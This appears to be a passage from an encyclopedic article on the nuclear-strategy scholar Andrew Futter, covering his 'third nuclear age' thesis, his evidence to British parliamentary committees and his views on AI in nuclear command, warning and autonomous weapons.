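| Hedgers and balancers | Britain, China, Germany, India, Iran |
| Technological transformers | Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Nuclear traditionalists | France, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, United States |

Activists and protestors want to change the rules. Indonesia, for example, criticises the nuclear powers for failing to disarm and supports the ban treaty, as do most of its neighbours. Hedgers and balancers keep more than one option open, as Iran did for years by enriching uranium far beyond its civilian needs while denying that it wanted a bomb. South Korea, a technological transformer, has no nuclear weapons, so it has built conventional missiles and missile defences to counter North Korea's. Traditionalists such as France, which treats its nuclear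 weapons as the final guarantee of its security, rely on the older form of nuclear deterrence.

The camps only partly match who has nuclear weapons. All five traditionalists have them and none of the activists does, but the other two camps are mixed.

A reviewer for the Russian think tank PIR Center objects in *The Nuclear Article of Faith* (2025) that the method for assigning countries to camps is unclear. The common headings partly answer this objection by ensuring that every chapter addresses similar questions, but they don't supply a rule for using the answers to assign a country to a camp.

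The reviewer also doubts that the United States is a traditionalist, because its policy shifts with the party in power, but grants that it has "undoubtedly" been one for the past decade. Futter and Zala's 2021 article gives a better reason for doubt, since it describes the United States as the world leader in strategic non-nuclear weapons, and that sounds like a technological transformer. The team could reply that the United States still relies most on its nuclear arsenal, but many countries plainly belong partly in two camps.

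A related complaint is that the book doesn't explain how a country moves from one camp to another. South Africa, for example, built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and is now among the activists. A scheme that records only countries' current positions is of limited use for predicting how those positions will change.

The reviewer's criticism that the book is too idealistic is weaker. The reviewer treats the four camps as a proposed system for managing nuclear relations, whereas Futter and his colleagues present them in the introduction as a way to describe the approaches countries already take. The team does not seem to have replied to the review in print.

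### Is it really a new age?

Futter and Zala concede that history doesn't divide neatly into ages. Policies and technologies overlap, the usual scheme makes most sense from an American perspective, and revisionist historians dispute the standard picture of a cautious Cold War. But Futter and Zala argue that treating everything since 1945 as one period makes it harder to see what is new. They add that a reader can reject the scheme and still study its effects, because officials who believe in a new age act on that belief.

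The reply works well for the second age, which American strategists talked about while changing American policy, but less well for the third, which in 2021 was a forecast by scholars. Futter and Zala's own test is that an age exists once the idea behind it is widely held and has changed what governments do.

The idea has spread, but others count nuclear ages differently. Futter thanked Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who helped popularise the second nuclear age, for suggestions on his 2022 paper for the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. Yet the title of Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) still refers to a second age, and Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, writes of a "second nuclear century". The Carnegie Endowment, the think tank where Ankit Panda works, includes two contrasting endorsements on its web page for his book *The New Nuclear Age*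 (2025). Futter recommends the book as a guide to the third nuclear age, while the political scientist Todd Sechser praises it for pointing out that many supposedly new threats "are in fact not new at all".

Whether governments are changing their nuclear forces because of non-nuclear weapons matters more than the label. The 2021 article was fairly precise on that question, but the later work is looser. The third age now also includes the decline of arms control, a world of several great powers, the ban treaty and the demand for nuclear energy. Others have broadened the idea further. APLN's *Strategic Stability and Nuclear Salience*, on Japan and South Korea, introduces the third age as a matter of "multipolarity and a shift in power dynamics". The broader version is probably a more accurate picture of nuclear politics, but it is much harder to test because almost any nuclear news can count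 as evidence for it.

In 2021 Futter and Zala wrote that the world was "on the cusp" of a third nuclear age but could still avoid it. The project's website now describes this age as the one "in which we are living".

Futter may settle on a tighter definition in the single-author book that was to complete the project. He planned to finish it in 2025. Oxford University Press is publishing it as *The Third Nuclear Age* (2026), with chapters on whose nuclear age it is, the security dilemma, great-power competition and the links between nuclear technology, climate and development. In mid-2026, one bookseller's listing, *Third Nuclear Age* (2026), gave the publication date as 24 September, while another's gave it as about 24 December. By early December there was no sign that the book had come out.

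## Advice to governments and views on artificial intelligence

Futter has advised both people who manage nuclear weapons and people who want to abolish them. He has given evidence to British parliamentary committees since 2013. In 2018 he spoke to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, and to US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces.

Futter's own university, Leicester, wrote the main account of his influence for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. Leicester wanted credit for the effects of its research, so it had a reason to emphasize them.

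### Evidence to Parliament

In September 2013, Futter and Zala sent the House of Commons Defence Committee evidence on missile defences and long-range conventional missiles. It did not mention cyberattacks. The University of Leicester refers to it as Futter's 2014 evidence and wrongly describes it as an outline of how cyber risks would alter deterrence. The university was trying to show the influence of research that began a month after the evidence was sent.

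Futter and Zala repeated their argument that American conventional superiority would discourage other countries from disarming, and added remedies. The United States could time its missile defences to follow nuclear reductions, so that "the shield is only lifted after the sword has been buried". Because this would still leave rivals facing stronger American conventional forces, they also wanted arms control treaties to cover long-range conventional weapons. They asked the British government to raise the matter in Washington and the committee to discuss it in its report.

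The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Deterrence in the twenty-first century* (2014) has a short section on advanced conventional weapons. It cites Futter and Zala's evidence on American policy but leaves out their warning that the policy would backfire. The MPs were more hopeful than Futter and Zala. They thought that such weapons might one day take over the core role of nuclear deterrence, and left the question to a later committee.

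In 2015 Futter warned the same committee that cyber risks might make British nuclear weapons "less credible, useable or efficacious in the years to come", according to the university. The inquiry, listed in UK Parliament's *Flexible Response?* (2015), was compiling a checklist of threats for the government's defence review. The university also says that part of a 2016 parliamentary briefing on nuclear security drew on his expertise. A House of Commons Library paper on Trident recommended his work as further reading that year.

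Futter appeared in person before a House of Lords committee in July 2018, alongside Ulrike Franke, a specialist in military drones. According to the UK Parliament transcript, when Lord Jopling asked how far cyber threats had compromised Britain's nuclear weapons, Futter replied that "the people who know would not tell me". He thought a hidden compromise was possible but unlikely. He said even a suspicion could matter, because if confidence that the weapons would work fell from 99% to 60%, Britain would need a different debate about whether it had the right ones.

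Futter also mentioned the argument that leaders who aren't sure what an enemy has done to their systems might become more cautious, though his published work mostly stresses the danger that they would fire early.

### Briefings and campaign groups

Futter briefed the Cabinet Office twice in 2018. A policy adviser there, whom the university does not name, called the briefings "a really important contribution to our thinking". Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wrote that Futter's work had been "significantly influential" in his thinking about cyber threats to nuclear command and control, and that many other parliamentarians had told him the same. The university gathered both statements as testimonials for the assessment. Browne's is more useful because he is named and identifies the subject on which his thinking changed. Neither the adviser nor Browne identifies a decision that the government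 made differently.

The university says that Futter was invited to "brief" US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), though STRATCOM's *Academic Alliance Speaker Series* lists the event, on 29 November 2018, as one of several talks by academics. The organisers' preview listed 11 points about cyber threats as the subject. An undated set of Futter's slides has the same title and number of points, so it is probably from this talk or a similar one. In the slides he recommends posting cyber specialists at nuclear facilities, having outsiders test the defences by attacking them, and setting up a global centre for sharing warnings of cyberattacks. He also criticises American attempts to hack other countries' nuclear and missile programmes as a dangerous precedent.

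Futter's work with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is better documented. In 2017 NTI convened a group of former officials, military officers and other experts to study cyber threats to American nuclear weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* blog called Futter a "key member" of the group in its introduction to an interview with him. The group published its report in 2018, and the UN's disarmament research institute later cited it. The university goes further, calling his research "vital" to NTI's lobbying in Washington on the basis of a testimonial from an NTI executive. The citations are evidence that people read the group's report, but not of how much Futter contributed to it.

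The available account of Futter's work with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) comes from his university. ICAN, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in bringing about the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, invited him to help shape its research plans and contribute to a 2020 briefing paper on emerging technology. In 2018 he had told the House of Lords that the treaty would not bring disarmament "tomorrow" but showed how campaigners could change the climate of opinion.

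### Evidence since 2020

In May 2022, Futter gave evidence for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022). The peers asked why Britain had raised the ceiling on its nuclear stockpile to 260 warheads. Futter said he didn't know, but his best guess was a practical reason, such as making room for both old and new warheads during a changeover. He doubted that Russian missile defences were the main cause, because Britain would then have planned more missile tubes for its next submarines, but it had planned fewer.

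Futter accepted that the higher ceiling weakened Britain's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Otherwise his advice was conventional. He saw "nothing to be lost" by staying vague about when Britain would use nuclear weapons, and thought that a country that wants them must pay to keep them safe. ICAN, which he has advised, would disagree with much of this.

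He seems to have become less worried about hypersonic missiles. In 2018 he listed them first among the technologies likely to pose the greatest future threats. In 2022 he told the peers that people had exaggerated their novelty and that they meant little for British nuclear deterrence, though they could make a regional war more dangerous. He had explained why in his 2021 primer for European policymakers, noting that many ballistic missiles already fly as fast and that some can manoeuvre too.

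### What AI might do in nuclear forces

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of five technologies in the primer. Futter defines it as software that can do tasks that would need intelligence if a person did them. He divides it into "narrow" AI, which works within its programming towards a set goal, and "general" AI, which learns from data. Most specialists would call the second kind machine learning and count much of it as narrow. Futter mentions superintelligence only to say that it isn't what he means by "general".

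He wrote this in March 2021, 20 months before the release of ChatGPT, and his account of AI does not cover large language models. Most of the AI then in nuclear forces followed fixed "if-then" rules, which militaries preferred because they could predict the results. Futter thought militaries would be slower to adopt more ambitious systems because training data was scarce and had to be kept secure, and because it was hard to know how a system had reached its answer.

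Software for nuclear warning and decision support could sift satellite and radar data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time and more reliable information. Futter thinks this could make nuclear crises safer. The danger is that people may trust the computer's output too readily (automation bias) or be reluctant to believe it because nobody can see how it reached its conclusion (a trust gap).

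An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. Even if the system never misses an attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Officers who have watched it work properly for years may still believe the next alarm. If better software cut false alarms to one day in ten million, about 10 of every 11 alarms would be real, and an officer who distrusted the system would usually be wrong. But ten million days is more than 27,000 years, so nobody could confirm the improvement from experience.

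Language models only partly change this picture. They could summarise intelligence for a commander without special training on nuclear data, but they can't supply real examples of a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. A fluent explanation might also lead commanders to trust a model without good reason, since it need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

AI could combine images and signals from many sensors, some on swarming drones, to track missiles and submarines that survive by hiding. In the earlier example, 20 of state B's missiles survive state A's first strike, and A's defences can stop 15. If better tracking lets A destroy ten of those 20, its defences can stop the other ten, and B no longer has a secure second strike. Futter notes that the same tools could help verify arms control agreements. They can only do this once governments have an agreement to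 verify, but the danger arises as soon as B suspects that A can see its missiles.

Some cruise missiles already steer by comparing the ground below with a stored map, which Futter counts as a basic form of AI. Smarter guidance could let a conventional warhead destroy a target that once required a nuclear one. Fewer people might die in such an attack, but a government might be more willing to order a counterforce strike.

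Futter's main example of an autonomous delivery vehicle is Russia's Status-6, or Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo designed to travel with little human control. Other vehicles might wait near their targets, as Israel's Harpy drone does. Such weapons presumably appeal because they could get past defences or retaliate after their owner had lost contact with them, but without that contact leaders might be unable to call them back. In 2022 Futter told the Lords that Russia's new delivery systems were just different ways of doing "the same thing". This is consistent with his worry about Poseidon, since a weapon can add little to Russia's power to destroy cities and still be harder to control.

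An enemy could also exploit AI's weaknesses by corrupting the data a system learns from, feeding false signals to its sensors or jamming its communications. A state could use these methods to hide its missiles from a rival, but they could also work against its own warning system, which might start a war.

### A narrow ban

Futter told the Lords in 2018 that trying to ban AI altogether "kind of misses the point", because the category is too big. He wanted governments to start with something specific that they all hoped never to see, such as an autonomous nuclear-armed submarine drone, and work backwards to a rule. Franke was more doubtful about banning autonomous weapons in general. She said that civilian companies would keep developing the software and that militaries could easily adapt it.

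In the primer he used this approach to propose that European leaders and the European Union work towards a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, very narrowly defined. He saw some chance of success because the nuclear-armed states, apart from Russia with its torpedo, seemed determined to keep a human involved in the most critical decisions. But Russia is a large exception, because it would have to give up a weapon it was already developing, which the other states apparently don't want anyway.

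A ban on autonomous weapons would also do nothing about automation bias. When an officer approves whatever the computer recommends, a human is still involved, and the missile he launches need not be autonomous. Futter's other proposal addresses this problem more directly. He wants academics and other professionals to teach senior policymakers what the technology can do and where it fails, probably with help from the private companies that develop much of it. This is cheap and sensible, but a well-taught leader might still have only minutes to question a warning.

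In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like Futter, they focused on one outcome that both sides wanted to avoid rather than on AI as a whole. Their statement covers the decision to launch, whereas Futter's ban would cover a type of weapon. The statement has no means of verification and does not bind Russia. It also leaves both governments free to use AI in the warnings and advice that would inform their leaders' decision.

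### Manageable risks and a third nuclear age

In the primer, Futter set out to show that some of the dangers from new technology were "more marginal, established and manageable" than people often claimed. A month earlier, he and Zala had predicted that non-nuclear weapons would probably lead to an arms race and a third nuclear age. A policymaker who read both could reasonably be unsure how serious the dangers were.

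Much of the difference between the primer and the article comes from what Futter was assessing. In the primer he mostly takes one technology at a time, and a hypersonic missile or a piece of tracking software looks less alarming on its own. He adds in the introduction, as he argues in the article, that the combined effects matter more than any single development. In both works, he treats politics as more important than technology.

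The two are harder to reconcile on what governments will do. Futter offers European leaders a list of practical steps, including talks with Russia on missile defence and limits on anti-satellite weapons, but in the article he and Zala doubted that restraint would come soon. The fairest reading of his position is probably that the risks are manageable in principle but the governments concerned may decline to manage them. Calling the risks manageable is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, especially for Europeans, who can't make decisions for Washington, Moscow or Beijing.

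In *Disruptive technology and nuclear risks*, a 2022 article in *Survival*, Futter wrote that the risks were "real and growing" but "should not be insurmountable", because their causes were political and governments had political ways to reduce them. AI has since become more prominent in the field. By 2026 Paul Bracken, whose work on the hunt for mobile missiles the primer had drawn on, was describing a nuclear age as "AI-driven".
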